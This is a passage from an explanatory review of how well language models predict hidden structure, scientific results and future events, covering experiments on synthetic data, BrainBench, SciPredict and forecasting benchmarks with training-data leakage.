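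The other experiment used Markov chains, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on the current one. Each text began with a new random table of these probabilities for eight symbols, followed by 512 symbols generated from the table. Finzi and colleagues then removed *h* rows of the table. The best way to predict the next symbol is to look up the current symbol's row. If that row is missing, the predictor has to estimate the probabilities from what followed that symbol earlier in the text. For example, if A has followed C thirty out of forty times, the predictor should give A a high probability the next time C appears.

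A small three-layer transformer first learned to look up probabilities in a table, and later learned to estimate missing ones. When only some of the table's rows were present, its loss fell to the theoretical value for a predictor that looks up those rows and estimates the others. The program that wrote the texts never estimates anything, because it always has the whole table.

The Markov-chain experiment is a small example of Yudkowsky's claim that a predictor may need abilities that the source of the text lacks. The networks acquired the most epiplexity, or learnable structure, in the mixed cases that required both methods. Finzi and colleagues think there is probably no fixed limit on how much longer the best efficient predictor can be than the program that generated the data, but they haven't proved it.

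### Three rules run for 48 steps

Finzi and colleagues also gave networks the complete starting row of a cellular automaton and had them predict the row 48 steps later. The rows had 64 cells, and the networks had one to nine layers. They ran the experiment with three rules of almost identical length, and the results differed greatly.

| Rule | What happened in training |
|---|---|
| 15 | The loss quickly fell to its minimum |
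| 30 | The loss made no progress |
| 54 | The loss fell slowly and kept falling with more computation |

Rule 15 is easy because each step moves the whole row one place to the right and flips every bit. After 48 steps the flips cancel, so on a ring the network only has to copy the starting row, shifted 48 places.

The network has all the inputs here and has to run rule 30 forwards, which an ordinary program can do in 3,072 simple operations by updating 64 cells 48 times. Finzi and colleagues' description of the output as inherently intractable to predict with limited computation therefore needs qualifying. The same kind of network also learned to run the rule forwards for four or eight steps. So the failure at 48 steps is due to these networks rather than to a one-way function or missing information. They have to produce the answer directly and may not have enough layers for so many successive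 updates. Training also has little to build on, because working out the row after 24 steps would probably help no more than undoing half the rounds of a weak hash.

Rule 54 produces small patterns that travel along the row and change in regular ways when they collide. A network that recognises some of these patterns can predict part of the final row without simulating every step, and its predictions improve a little with each type of collision it learns. With enough computation, a network that wrote out intermediate rows outperformed those that predicted the final row directly. Until then, the limit on computation had led the direct networks to learn more about the patterns than the rule specifies.

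### Chess games in two orders

Finzi and colleagues tried a similar comparison on data that people had produced, using games from the online chess site Lichess. They wrote each game in two ways, either as the moves followed by the final board or as the final board followed by the moves. When the moves come first, the network can work out the final board by updating the position after each move. When the board comes first, the network has to predict the moves that led to it, taking the final position into account throughout.

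The models had 1 million to 160 million parameters and trained on about 5 billion characters in each order. At larger training budgets, the models that saw the board first had higher loss and more epiplexity. The extra loss is error that a better predictor could avoid, as with ordinary text read backwards. At small budgets the two orders did not differ, probably because the models had learned only surface patterns that both orders share.

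The researchers then trained 10-million-parameter versions on 50,000 examples of two other tasks. The two orders led to equal accuracy on the first task, difficult chess puzzles. The second task was to judge which side was ahead and by how much, with nine answers based on the evaluations of the chess program Stockfish. The model that had seen the board first was clearly better at this. Finzi and colleagues conclude that the harder order had forced it to develop a richer representation of the board.

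This is plausible, but the format of the tasks allows a simpler explanation. In the judging task, the model sees a board and must produce something that follows from it. One model had trained on similar text, with the board first, while the other had seen boards only at the end of a game. The advantage disappeared on the puzzles, which consist of moves. The better judging result could therefore come partly from practice at reading a board that comes first, regardless of how hard the moves were to infer. Repeating the judging task with the same positions described by their moves would help separate the two explanations.

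Either way, the model with the higher loss was more useful for the judging task. Total loss on a text is therefore a poor guide to what a network learned from training on it.

### From synthetic tasks to web text

The networks that succeeded could improve gradually. In a linear congruential sequence with a modulus of 2,048, a network that learns to copy the last binary digit narrows 2,048 possible answers to 1,024, which reduces its uncertainty by one bit, and copying another digit removes another bit. Networks can also gradually improve their estimates of a missing row of a Markov chain, because even a few observations help. There is no obvious way to make similar partial progress in predicting Rule 30 after 48 steps or the output of a sound hash.

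As with small parities, gradual improvement isn't always visible in the loss. The networks that learned new generators appeared to make no progress for a long time, and on ordinary training data nobody knows in advance which plateaus will end.

These experiments also used far more relevant training data than ordinary text would provide. For the modulus of 2²², Tao and Barkeshli generated a training set of about 5.4 billion tokens, nearly all of it useful for learning one type of generator. Web text might contain only a few lines of such output.

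Some results suggest that mixing different kinds of sequence need not prevent learning. A network trained on four types of generator at once reached over 90% accuracy on all of them, and by the 128th number its internal activity clearly distinguished the types, although the data did not label them. But it needed about 512 numbers to match separate networks given 128, even after twice as many training steps. In another test, adding a fixed share of easier sequences ended the plateau at 2¹⁸, and the examples did not have to be ordered from easy to hard. Web text also contains easy and hard versions of many problems, such as worked factorisations of small numbers and tables of factorisations of large ones. This may help networks learn methods that carry over from small cases to large ones, though trial division is not such a method.

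The researchers also chose how to write the numbers. Tao and colleagues wrote large numbers in base 256, which suits moduli that are powers of two, and found that base 243 worked better for powers of three. Web pages normally print numbers in base 10, and a language model's tokens may split them in ways unrelated to the calculation. A network might therefore fail to learn from a web page what it could learn from the same numbers in a better format.

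Finzi and colleagues estimated the epiplexity, or learnable structure, of real data using models of up to 160 million parameters. They found more of it in web text than in the same number of tokens of chess games or small images. This supports the idea that models can learn a great deal from web text, but the estimate includes everything a model learns, such as spelling and grammar, and doesn't isolate what it learns by inferring facts the author left out.

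Of these experiments, the Markov chains with missing rows are probably the closest to ordinary writing. A doctor's notes may never state how readily the doctor orders a scan, but several pages of them provide evidence, and even a rough estimate improves the next prediction. The same kind of inference helps with court reports and product reviews, so documents on unrelated subjects all train a language model to make it. Unlike most real notes, the synthetic texts were guaranteed to contain enough evidence to recover most of what the author knew.

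## How much of a paper's results can be predicted from its methods?

A method section might say that fifty people took caffeine and fifty took a placebo, and that everyone then pressed one of two buttons depending on the colour of a light. The results might begin:

> The mean reaction time was 437 ms with the placebo and 412 ms with caffeine (standard deviation 60 ms in both groups; t = 2.08, p = 0.04).

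Here *t* is the difference between the groups divided by how much such differences typically vary by chance, and *p* is the probability of a difference at least this large if caffeine had no effect.

Suppose a reader has just read "437 ms with the placebo" and expects caffeine to shorten reaction times by 15 ms, with a standard deviation of 20 ms for their uncertainty about the effect. Chance differences between the groups add more uncertainty, so the reader's average loss on the caffeine group's mean is about 6.6 bits. Of this, about 0.8 bits is for the direction of the difference, compared with 1 bit for someone who has no idea whether caffeine speeds people up. Another 2.4 bits is for the rough size of the difference, and the other 3.3 bits is for the final digit, because all ten digits are about equally likely.

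Better knowledge of caffeine would remove only a small part of this loss. The average of fifty people varies by about 8.5 ms depending on who takes part and how alert they are that day, so even a reader who knew the true average for everyone who might have taken part would lose about 5.1 bits on each mean. The missing information is a hidden fact, found only in the researchers' data.

The numbers at the end of the sentence mostly require arithmetic:

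*t* = (437 − 412) / (60 × √(2/50)) = 25 / 12 = 2.08.

Rounding leaves some uncertainty about *t*, because researchers normally calculate it from the unrounded data. The printed means and standard deviations are consistent with any *t* from about 1.98 to 2.18, so even a predictor with perfect arithmetic would have a loss of about 3.8 bits on *t*. But once the text gives *t* as 2.08, the group sizes determine that *p* is 0.04.

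The table compares two readers. The first has only a rough idea of what such studies find, does no arithmetic, and treats every placebo mean from 300 to 699 ms, every *t* from 2.00 to 3.99, and every *p* from 0.01 to 0.05 as equally likely. The second knows the true averages and calculates perfectly, but hasn't seen the data.

| Printed number | Loss with rough knowledge and no arithmetic | Loss with true averages and perfect arithmetic |
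|---|---|---|
| 437 | 8.6 bits | 5.1 bits |
| 412 | 6.6 bits | 5.1 bits |
| *t* = 2.08 | 7.6 bits | 3.8 bits |
| *p* = 0.04 | 2.3 bits | 0 |
| Total | about 25 bits | about 14 bits |

The assumptions are invented but realistic enough to show the proportions. Better prediction could save about 11 of the 25 bits, slightly more than half of them through arithmetic unrelated to caffeine. No predictor that sees only the text could save the other 14, even with unlimited computation.

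### Choosing between two abstracts

Luo, Rechardt and colleagues (2024), in *Large language models surpass human experts in predicting neuroscience results*, tested how well models predict the main findings of real studies. Neuroscientists took abstracts published in the *Journal of Neuroscience* in 2023 and altered the results, but kept the background and methods the same. For example, they swapped the roles of two brain regions or replaced "decreases" with "increases". The test, BrainBench, has 200 pairs of original and altered abstracts, and the task is to pick the original.

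Luo and colleagues computed each model's average log loss per token on both versions and counted the version with the lower loss as its choice, rather than asking it a question. Fifteen models averaged 81.4% accuracy, while 171 neuroscientists averaged 63.4%. Among the fifth of human answers with the highest self-rated expertise, accuracy was 66.2%. Models with 7 billion parameters did about as well as larger ones, and base models did slightly better than versions trained for conversation.

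We can roughly convert these accuracies into bits. A predictor that is right 81.4% of the time, and always gives its choice that probability, has an average loss of 0.69 bits, compared with 1 bit for even odds. At the experts' accuracy, the average loss is 0.95 bits. By this measure, the models removed about 30% of the uncertainty about which finding was real, and the experts about 5%.

The models used the rest of the abstract. When Luo and colleagues showed them only the sentences containing the altered results, their accuracy fell sharply. It also fell when the surrounding text came from other studies in the same branch of neuroscience. So the models didn't choose the real findings merely because they sounded more natural on their own.

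Researchers write an abstract after they know the results. Someone who has found that a brain region matters for memory will probably introduce the study differently from someone who has found that it doesn't. The background and methods in BrainBench may therefore contain hints that a plan written before the experiment would lack. Such hints would make the test less informative about whether a model could help plan research. They matter less for the effect of log loss in pretraining, because papers on the web contain them too.

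Another concern is that the models might have seen the abstracts in training. Luo and colleagues compared each model's loss on a passage with how well the file-compression program zlib could compress it. If a passage is hard to compress but easy for the model to predict, the model has probably memorised it. The Gettysburg Address showed this pattern, but the BrainBench abstracts didn't. The check is limited, because it failed to distinguish scientific articles that were in some models' training data from ones that weren't. A model trained on an article once may not have memorised it, but may still assign a slightly higher probability to its real finding.

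A model trained from scratch provides better evidence. *Matching domain experts by training from scratch on domain knowledge* (2024) describes versions of GPT-2, a small model design from 2019, trained only on neuroscience publications. Luo and colleagues report that such a model beat the experts on BrainBench, although its training data excluded preprints and the test abstracts. They also found that models did no better on abstracts from early 2023 than on later ones, as one would expect if earlier copies had not leaked into the training data.

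The models also beat the experts on another 100 test pairs, which GPT-4 generated. The gap was smaller on these pairs, according to *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, so the size of the models' advantage depends partly on who or what alters the abstracts.

### Reading the abstracts backwards

Models can do well on BrainBench even when they are trained on backwards text. Luo, Ramscar and Love (2024), in *Beyond Human-Like Processing*, trained GPT-2 models on twenty years of neuroscience articles with all the characters reversed, so that the conclusion came first, then the results, then the methods, with every word spelled backwards. These models had a higher loss than models trained on normal text, but they were no worse at BrainBench. The reversed model with 124 million parameters matched human experts, and the one with 774 million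 beat them.

Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison more carefully in *Probability Consistency in Large Language Models*. The first experiment used a different list of tokens for the reversed text and omitted the marker that should begin each sequence, so the two losses weren't strictly comparable. The new models shared one list of tokens and were trained on the same passages, with only the order of the tokens changed. As with ordinary web text, forward models had a slightly lower loss and the gap grew with model size, but forward and reversed models again did not differ significantly on BrainBench.

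The equal scores make sense because BrainBench compares the probabilities of whole texts. Let *M* be the background and methods, *R* the real results and *R′* the altered ones. Then

log P(*M*, *R*) − log P(*M*, *R′*) = log P(*R*|*M*) − log P(*R′*|*M*).

This is how a forward model compares the versions. The same difference also equals

[log P(*R*) − log P(*R′*)] + [log P(*M*|*R*) − log P(*M*|*R′*)],

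which a backward model can compute by learning how common each finding is and what kind of study usually produces it. A one-way function could make the two calculations disagree for a limited predictor, but there is little sign of one in these abstracts.

Luo, Ramscar and Love conclude that transformers are general pattern learners, and they warn against treating success on such tests as evidence of human-like language processing. That seems right. The pairs that were hard for models also differed from those that were hard for experts. Luo and colleagues measured how hard each pair was for models and for experts, and found a correlation of only 0.15 between the two groups, but 0.75 between different models.

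The experiments don't settle whether the models understand neuroscience. A scientist who already knew a result would need a good understanding of the field to judge whether the methods were likely to produce it. But a model can get a high BrainBench score without working through an experiment from beginning to end. A fairly small network can do so by learning which findings tend to go with which brain regions, drugs and tasks, and that knowledge also lowers its loss on new papers.

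### Producing the answer

Models did much worse when they had to predict results in more detail. *SciPredict* (Sehwag, Lau and colleagues, 2026) has 405 questions about experiments in 33 subfields of physics, biology and chemistry, all taken from papers that appeared after March 2025. For each question, the model reads a description of the experiment and what the researchers measured, then predicts the outcome. About 40% of the questions are multiple choice, 32% require a written answer and 28% require a number.

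Fifteen models without web access scored between 14% and 26%. Experts working in their own subfields scored about 20%. If every multiple-choice question had four options and one correct answer, random guessing would contribute about 10 percentage points, so the weakest models were not far above chance. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at about 25% without extra background information. Developers have since released stronger models, so the best score may now exceed 26%.

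One of the numerical questions shows why the scores are so low. It involves two devices for controlling light, made of different materials, and the task is to predict how far the output of one of them drifted over 16 minutes. Answers from 7.2 to 8.8 decibels are accepted. An engineer might know that this device's material drifts more than the other and still have little basis for choosing 8 decibels rather than 4.

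One biology question is about how dopamine affects mice as they learn that a place where they once received shocks is now safe. The researchers switched dopamine signals on or off in two parts of the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The marking scheme lists seven statements an answer should contain, including that switching the signals on in one part makes the mice learn faster. If a model had an independent 80% chance of getting each statement right, it would get all seven right 21% of the time. In BrainBench, the same experiment could become a choice between the real pattern of results and its reverse.

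Predictions sometimes succeed because somebody has already made nearly the same measurement. In one example, a physicist had to predict a ratio from particle collisions and answered 0.4, partly because an earlier run at the same detector had given about that value. The accepted range was 0.25 to 0.40. A language model that remembers the earlier paper can lower its loss in the same way.

The experts in Sehwag and colleagues' study could tell which outcomes they were able to predict. They rated how predictable each outcome was without doing the experiment, from 1 (impossible for anyone to foresee) to 5 (easy to foresee). Their accuracy was about 5% on questions they rated 1 and about 80% on questions they rated 5. They got only 20% right overall, so at most about a quarter of the questions can have been rated 5.

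The models' own ratings of predictability were nearly useless. The models scored about 20% whether or not they rated an outcome as predictable, and their stated confidence was no better a guide. They did score higher on the questions that the experts had rated as predictable, so some outcomes were easier for the models too.

In BrainBench, by contrast, accuracy was higher when the difference in log loss was larger. But the two studies measured confidence differently. Luo and colleagues used the probabilities the models assigned to the text, while Sehwag and colleagues asked the models to rate their own confidence on a five-point scale. Most of the models in *SciPredict* had also been trained further to act as assistants, and Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration was no longer reliable after such training. The poor self-ratings therefore don't imply that a base model's next-token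 probabilities are badly calibrated on results sections. BrainBench doesn't fully establish that they are well calibrated either, because it shows only that accuracy rose with confidence, not that the probabilities matched the frequencies of the outcomes.

Sehwag and colleagues also tested whether the models lacked relevant knowledge. Giving them background facts chosen by experts raised accuracy by about 3 percentage points on average. Separate questions showed that the models had already learned more than 70% of these facts, but most models did worse when the researchers left those facts out. This suggests that a small part of the error arose because the models failed to use facts they had learned. However, the experts took some of the background from the papers themselves, so it may occasionally have hinted at the answer. Background notes that the models wrote for themselves usually lowered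 their accuracy.

### Survey experiments and AI research

Language models have done well at predicting how people respond to survey experiments, in which researchers show different groups different messages and compare their answers. In the 2024 working paper *AI Forecasting*, Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues collected 70 such experiments from the United States, with 476 measured effects and more than 105,000 participants. They asked GPT-4 to simulate the answers of representative Americans in each group, then compared the simulated groups. The predicted and actual effects had a correlation of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. GPT-4's predictions were at least as accurate as those of human forecasters.

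A correlation of 0.85 is high, but it saves only about 0.9 bits per effect if the predicted and actual effects follow a joint normal distribution. Knowing the prediction then reduces the standard deviation of one's uncertainty by 47%, and the saving is the same however many decimal places the paper prints. The correlation also doesn't measure whether the predictions are the right size, since doubling all of them would leave it unchanged. A forecaster would have to correct any such error to get the full saving.

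Leakage is unlikely to explain the result, because Hewitt and colleagues found that accuracy remained high on unpublished studies, which could not have been in GPT-4's training data. These studies also provide some protection against publication bias, since no journal had selected them for their findings. All the studies were *preregistered*, meaning that the researchers had recorded their plans in advance, which limits their freedom to look for a striking effect afterwards.

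Survey experiments may also suit language models unusually well, because participants read a text and respond to it. The training data contain a vast number of human responses to texts, but no comparable record of how dopamine signals in mice respond to light.

AI research has given less consistent results. *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which a model is given two research ideas and predicts which will do better on a set of benchmarks. Frontier models of the time, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, did no better than chance, even when they could look up papers. So having only two options doesn't guarantee a good score. Both options in this test are real ideas that researchers thought worth trying, so neither is likely to look out of place, whereas one of the two options in BrainBench is a real finding that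 somebody altered.

At least some of that failure was avoidable. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that smaller models matched or beat frontier models after training on many comparisons of this kind. The outcomes came from public leaderboards, which contain errors, and covered only language-processing research. Still, an improvement from training means the descriptions of the ideas contained usable clues that an untrained model had missed.

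*Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) tested whether models could rank possible changes to an AI system by how well they would work. It used more than 2,600 experiments from nine research settings, which had taken over 171,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. Giving the models knowledge from earlier experiments in the same setting raised the rank correlation between predicted and actual outcomes by 0.27, on a scale from −1 to 1. Across 13 models, this sometimes helped more than switching to a stronger model or letting the model reason for longer.

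When a system used the predictions to choose which experiments to run over several rounds, knowledge from the same setting increased the best improvement it found by 15.8%, and knowledge from other settings by 11.6%. These gains came from information that a paper's method section normally leaves out, such as how similar changes had turned out before.

### Why the scores differ so much

Much of the difference between BrainBench and *SciPredict* probably comes from the form of the questions. Suppose a test shows the reader of the caffeine study two versions of the results, one in which the caffeine group was faster and one in which it was slower by the same amount. The reader picks the faster version, and would be right 74% of the time over many studies with the same uncertainty. If the test instead asks for the difference between the groups to within 2.5 ms, the same reader would be right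 only about 9% of the time. That tolerance is 10% of the actual 25 ms difference, similar to what *SciPredict* allows in some numerical questions.

Someone who knew caffeine's true effect exactly would still meet that tolerance only 17% of the time, because the measured difference varies with who takes part. A score of 20% on precise numerical questions can therefore be close to the best possible for some noisy experiments, but it would be poor for a physics measurement that gives nearly the same value every time. The overall *SciPredict* score mixes both kinds, so we can't assume that all of the remaining 74% or more is room for improvement.

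Sehwag and colleagues tested the effect of format directly by removing the options from their multiple-choice questions and asking the models to write the answers. Accuracy fell for nearly all the models, although the experiments were the same. But format can't be the only factor, since frontier models scored no better than chance on the AI research test, which offered only two options.

Publication bias can make printed results more predictable than the experiments. With fifty people in each group and a standard deviation of 60 ms, a difference must be at least about 24 ms for *p* to fall below 0.05, the usual threshold for calling a result significant. If the reader knows that the journal prints only significant results, the chance that the caffeine group was faster rises from 74% to 88%, even though the reader knows no more about caffeine.

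A model trained on papers has to predict the printed text, so knowing what journals tend to publish lowers its log loss, as does knowing about drugs. The model might therefore get better at predicting papers without getting better at predicting experiments. This could contribute to the high scores on BrainBench, which uses only published abstracts, although Luo and colleagues didn't measure how much. This effect is less likely to explain the survey results, given GPT-4's accuracy on unpublished studies.

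Leakage would raise scores, so it can't explain the low scores on *SciPredict*. It could explain some of the success of general-purpose models on BrainBench, but not the success of the small models trained only on older publications.

The studies suggest that models can remove much of the uncertainty about the direction of a result in some fields, but far less of the uncertainty about its exact value. Further reductions are possible. For example, training one 7-billion-parameter model on more neuroscience papers raised its BrainBench accuracy by 3 percentage points. But accuracy on selected questions doesn't measure how many bits a methods section saves in predicting the results. Researchers could measure this by comparing a model's log loss on the same results section with and without the methods in front of it. The difference would be the saving for that model, and it might be larger for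 a model with more knowledge of the field.

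## How much of a reported event can be predicted from what came before it?

Suppose a news report begins, "The province elected a new governor on Sunday. The winner was", and only two candidates, Ortiz and Blake, had a chance. A model's loss on the winner's name is log₂(1/*p*) bits, where *p* is the probability it gave that name. A model with no other information about the race gives each candidate a probability of 0.5, so its loss is 1 bit whichever candidate won.

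Now suppose Ortiz led in the polls, and candidates with a similar lead win 80% of the time. A model that has learned this gives Ortiz a probability of 0.8. If Ortiz wins, the model's loss is 0.32 bits, which is 0.68 bits less than it would be with a 50% forecast. If Blake wins, its loss is 2.32 bits. Over many such races, the average is 0.72 bits. If nothing published before the vote supports a better forecast than 80%, no forecaster can get the average below 0.72 bits, because the remaining uncertainty is about what voters did on the day.

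The vote share is harder to predict than the winner's name. If the polls point to 52.5% for Ortiz with a standard deviation of 3 points, which implies the same 80% chance of winning, then a share printed to one decimal place adds about 6.2 bits to those needed for the name. Polls good enough to halve the standard deviation would reduce the total for the name and share by 1 bit.

News reports also tend to put the outcome first. An election report may name the winner in the headline and not mention the polls until the tenth paragraph. To predict the headline, a model must have learned about the polls from other documents, which may reveal the result.

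### Ten thousand reports of one election

Suppose the training set contains 10,000 documents that name Ortiz as the winner. A model that always assigns Ortiz a probability of 0.5 has a total loss of 10,000 bits on them. A model that always forecasts from the polls, without storing the result, loses about 3,200 bits. A model that stores the result after the first few reports loses almost nothing on the rest. Each further report strengthens the stored answer, so better forecasting soon has hardly any loss left to reduce.

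Developers normally shuffle the documents, so a model may read a biography of Governor Ortiz, written six years later, before it reads any report from election night. It may not be able to tell which came first, because most language models train on text without explicit information about time (Duderstadt and Helm, *A Model of the Language Process*, 2026). Adding dates helps somewhat. *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases* (2021) reports that training on text with its timestamp improved both recall of facts from the training period and the calibration of predictions about later ones.

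Many events, such as a school board vote covered by a small town's newspaper, appear in only one document. Memorizing the result doesn't help a model predict any other document, just as memorizing a password hash that appears only once doesn't. A model can lower its loss on thousands of such votes only by learning how they usually go. Shuffled pretraining therefore rewards forecasting, but probably mostly on obscure events, and reports of the most famous events may each contribute the least to forecasting ability.

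### What date order would change

If a model read everything in order of publication, its loss on the first reports of an election result would measure how well it had predicted that result. But *Specialists Learn Faster* (2026) points out that chronological and shuffled training have the same overall objective, because for any fixed parameters the average loss over the training set is the same in every order. A model that has stored every outcome still scores best, and storing the election result lowers its loss on the thousands of reports published after election night.

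Even the first update teaches a model both better judgement and how the world turned out. Lawrence Phillips expected this in a forum comment about how one might train a forecasting model. Raising the probability of "Ortiz" can strengthen the link between a lead in the polls and victory, or just the link between Ortiz and the office. Either change lowers the loss on the next report of the same election, but only the link between polls and victory helps predict the next election.

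Training on text in date order may even make it easier for a model to store facts. *Specialists Learn Faster* reports that, in tests on models with 110 million parameters, one trained chronologically needed 53 steps to replace an old fact with a new one, compared with 89 for one trained on shuffled text. But date order also causes forgetting. *TiC-LM* (2025) released 114 months of web pages to models one month at a time, and models that trained only on the new pages got significantly worse at predicting the old ones. Mixing old pages back in was essential to prevent this, because it gives the model more chances to store past facts, though it provides no information about future events.

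### Models that stop at a date

A model trained only on text from before an election can't have stored the result. Several groups have trained models on text from before a cutoff date, mainly to study history or to test financial predictions without hindsight.

*Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025) tested a close version of the election example with small language models. For five American presidential elections from 2000 to 2024, a model trained only on earlier text had to complete a passage with the winner's name. It got none right, and for 2000, 2008 and 2024 it named the sitting president. Its loss was not necessarily high, because the test recorded only the model's answer, and the model could still have given the true winner a probability of 0.3 or 0.4.

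Other groups measured the loss itself. In *DatedGPT*, Yan, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained twelve models with data cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. They tested the models on headlines about public companies from each quarter. The 2020 model's relative perplexity (a measure that rises with log loss) began rising around its cutoff and kept climbing steadily. The other models showed the same pattern at their own cutoffs.

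Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026), in *Introducing talkie*, used a much earlier cutoff, training a 13-billion-parameter model on English text from before 1931. They measured its loss on nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events from the *New York Times*. The loss rose after the cutoff, most sharply for events of the 1950s and 1960s, and then levelled off. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *A Language Model from 1913*, ran a similar test on 2,344 events from Wikipedia's timelines. The models included talkie, the modern Llama 3.1, and their own TypewriterLM, whose training text stops at 1913.

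| Model | Cutoff | Loss on earlier events (bits per byte) | Loss on later events (bits per byte) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 1.455 | 2.038 |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 1.235 | 1.604 |
| talkie | 1930 | 1.138 | 1.605 |
| Llama 3.1 (8B) | 2023 | 0.855 | 1.214 |

(The figure for Llama's later events rests on only 38 descriptions.)

For a description of 60 characters, TypewriterLM's increase is about 22 bits and talkie's is about 28. Llama's loss stays roughly flat across the three centuries its training data covers, so descriptions of later events aren't simply harder to predict.

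The test gives the model a description with no news leading up to it, so the model has to predict which event the sentence will be about, along with names and words that didn't exist before its cutoff. The 22 bits therefore don't isolate the model's failure to foresee an outcome. *Lüshi-1840* (2026), which ran a comparable test on a classical Chinese model, interprets the result as a measure of how much of a given year's record the model had trained on. That interpretation seems right for the English results too. The loss of Luo and colleagues' historical models began to rise shortly before their cutoffs, perhaps because the latest events had not yet been retold in the books in the training set.

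*Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) cites a 2021 finding that models get worse on text from after their training period and that scale alone doesn't fix this. A better test of foresight would take a model trained only on text from before an election, give it the real news from that period, and compare its loss on the winner's name with that of a model trained on the reports that followed. The DatedGPT models would allow this comparison, though Yan and colleagues used them for share prices instead.

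Date limits also fail in small ways. An earlier, smaller version of talkie could name the American president in 1936 and some of the laws he signed. Luo and colleagues traced one of TypewriterLM's errors to a periodical on mineral resources that began in 1882. Their source gave every volume the date of the first, so a volume describing the founding of Czechoslovakia in 1918 got past the filter.

### Forecasting tests that a good memory can pass

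The easiest way to test a forecaster is a *backtest*, in which it predicts past events as though they had not happened yet. A model trained on later reports of those events can recall the answers instead of predicting them, which makes many forecasting scores hard to trust.

Forecasting researchers usually measure accuracy with the *Brier score*, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. As with log loss, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they actually believe.

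*Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026) compared models with human forecasters on questions from before and after the models' training cutoffs. On questions from before the cutoff, the models' average Brier score was 0.11, far better than the humans' 0.232. On later questions, the models scored 0.24 and the humans 0.243. The questions were about equally hard for people in both periods, but the models' apparent skill almost vanished after the cutoff. Each model got worse at its own cutoff, September 2024 for GPT-5.1 and January 2025 for DeepSeek-V3.2, so the decline can't be explained by world events becoming harder to predict at some point. Telling a model to ignore what it knew about later events didn't fix the inflated scores on questions from before the cutoff.

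*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) found contrary evidence in a larger set of betting markets. For each Claude model it tested, scores before and after the cutoff differed by less than 0.03. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better after the cutoff, scoring 0.186 compared with 0.196 before it. Leakage appeared only when the analysis separated markets by trading volume. Heavily traded events were no harder to predict than obscure ones before the cutoff, but were harder after it.

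This is what we would expect if repeated reporting helps a model learn outcomes. Thousands of documents give the result of a national election, but very few record whether a minor bill left committee by Friday, so a model has little chance to store that outcome. The two papers' results may conflict mainly because their questions covered events of different prominence, though neither paper tested this directly.

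Sonnet 4.5's score after the cutoff also gives a rough idea of how much a model can foresee. A forecaster who used only the base rate would have scored 0.216. If Sonnet's probabilities were calibrated, its advantage over that forecaster was between 0.09 and 0.16 bits per question, out of about 0.9.

Search is a second source of leakage. *All Leaks Count, Some Count More* (2026) notes that later material gets past date filters when a page's metadata is unreliable. For example, a page first published in March can contain a paragraph added in June. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had matched the best human forecasters, describes one system that scored 0.108 in a backtest, compared with 0.111 for those forecasters. Its developers found leaks in 1.65% of its search results, and their test on live questions covered only 64 markets, too few to distinguish the system's performance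 from that of the market consensus.

Yan and colleagues measured the advantage of hindsight on 61,290 headlines about companies. Their models rated each headline as good, bad or neutral for the share price. When the models had trained only on text up to the year before the headline, a rating one standard deviation better was associated with a next-day return 0.283 percentage points higher. When the 2024 model rated all the headlines, the figure was 0.330. They also report a "lookahead premium" of 0.264 points, based on what the later model's ratings add to the earlier model's. But a second model without hindsight could also add something if it made different mistakes from the first, so the premium probably overstates the effect of hindsight.

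Some researchers try to correct backtests instead of discarding them. *Temporal Leakage in LLM Backtesting* (2026) proposes a leakage-adjusted score, which estimates how much leakage lowers a model's error on questions that resolved before its cutoff. Accuracy would change somewhat over time even without leakage, because a model also has fresher legitimate knowledge about events near its cutoff. The method therefore accounts for how hard each question was, using information such as the forecasts people made at the time.

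### Questions that nobody can answer yet

The more convincing reply is to ask only about the future. ForecastBench, a public test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, takes some of its questions from prediction markets and generates others from databases of economic figures, share prices and armed conflicts. Nobody knows the answers when forecasters submit their probabilities, so neither training nor search can reveal them. The test scores forecasts on the Brier Index, where 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess, according to Epoch AI.

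In July 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that AI had probably caught up with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in forecasting tournaments. The institute cautioned that the results were more consistent with AI matching superforecasters than outperforming them. The superforecaster median still ranked first, with an index of 69.3, on the tournament leaderboard that Lightning Rod described in *AI reaches human superforecaster range*.

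The main weakness of this result is its old human baseline, not leakage. The institute last collected forecasts from superforecasters in 2024, and it compares them with newer models using a statistical adjustment that becomes less reliable with time. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that this measures AI against human performance at a single point in the past. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' services, so it has an interest in the answer, but the institute concedes the point and planned a new human round for autumn 2026. Early leads can also disappear. Four Google DeepMind models were above the superforecaster median on the preliminary leaderboard in March 2026, but three had dropped below it by April, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* (2026). That article reports Brier scores on market questions of about 0.039 for superforecasters and 0.059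 for the best AI.

Scores on ForecastBench's market questions are hard to interpret because the benchmark shows forecasters the current market price, so they can do well by copying it. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) checked whether any of the benchmark's 527 forecasters had beaten that price. Of those with enough resolved questions to test, 442 did worse than the price, and none did better after a correction for multiple comparisons.

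Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a more direct contest in which AI bots and a team of professional forecasters answer the same questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the head-to-head scores of a team of the best bots, where zero means a tie with the professionals.

| Season | Bot team's score |
|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 |
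| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

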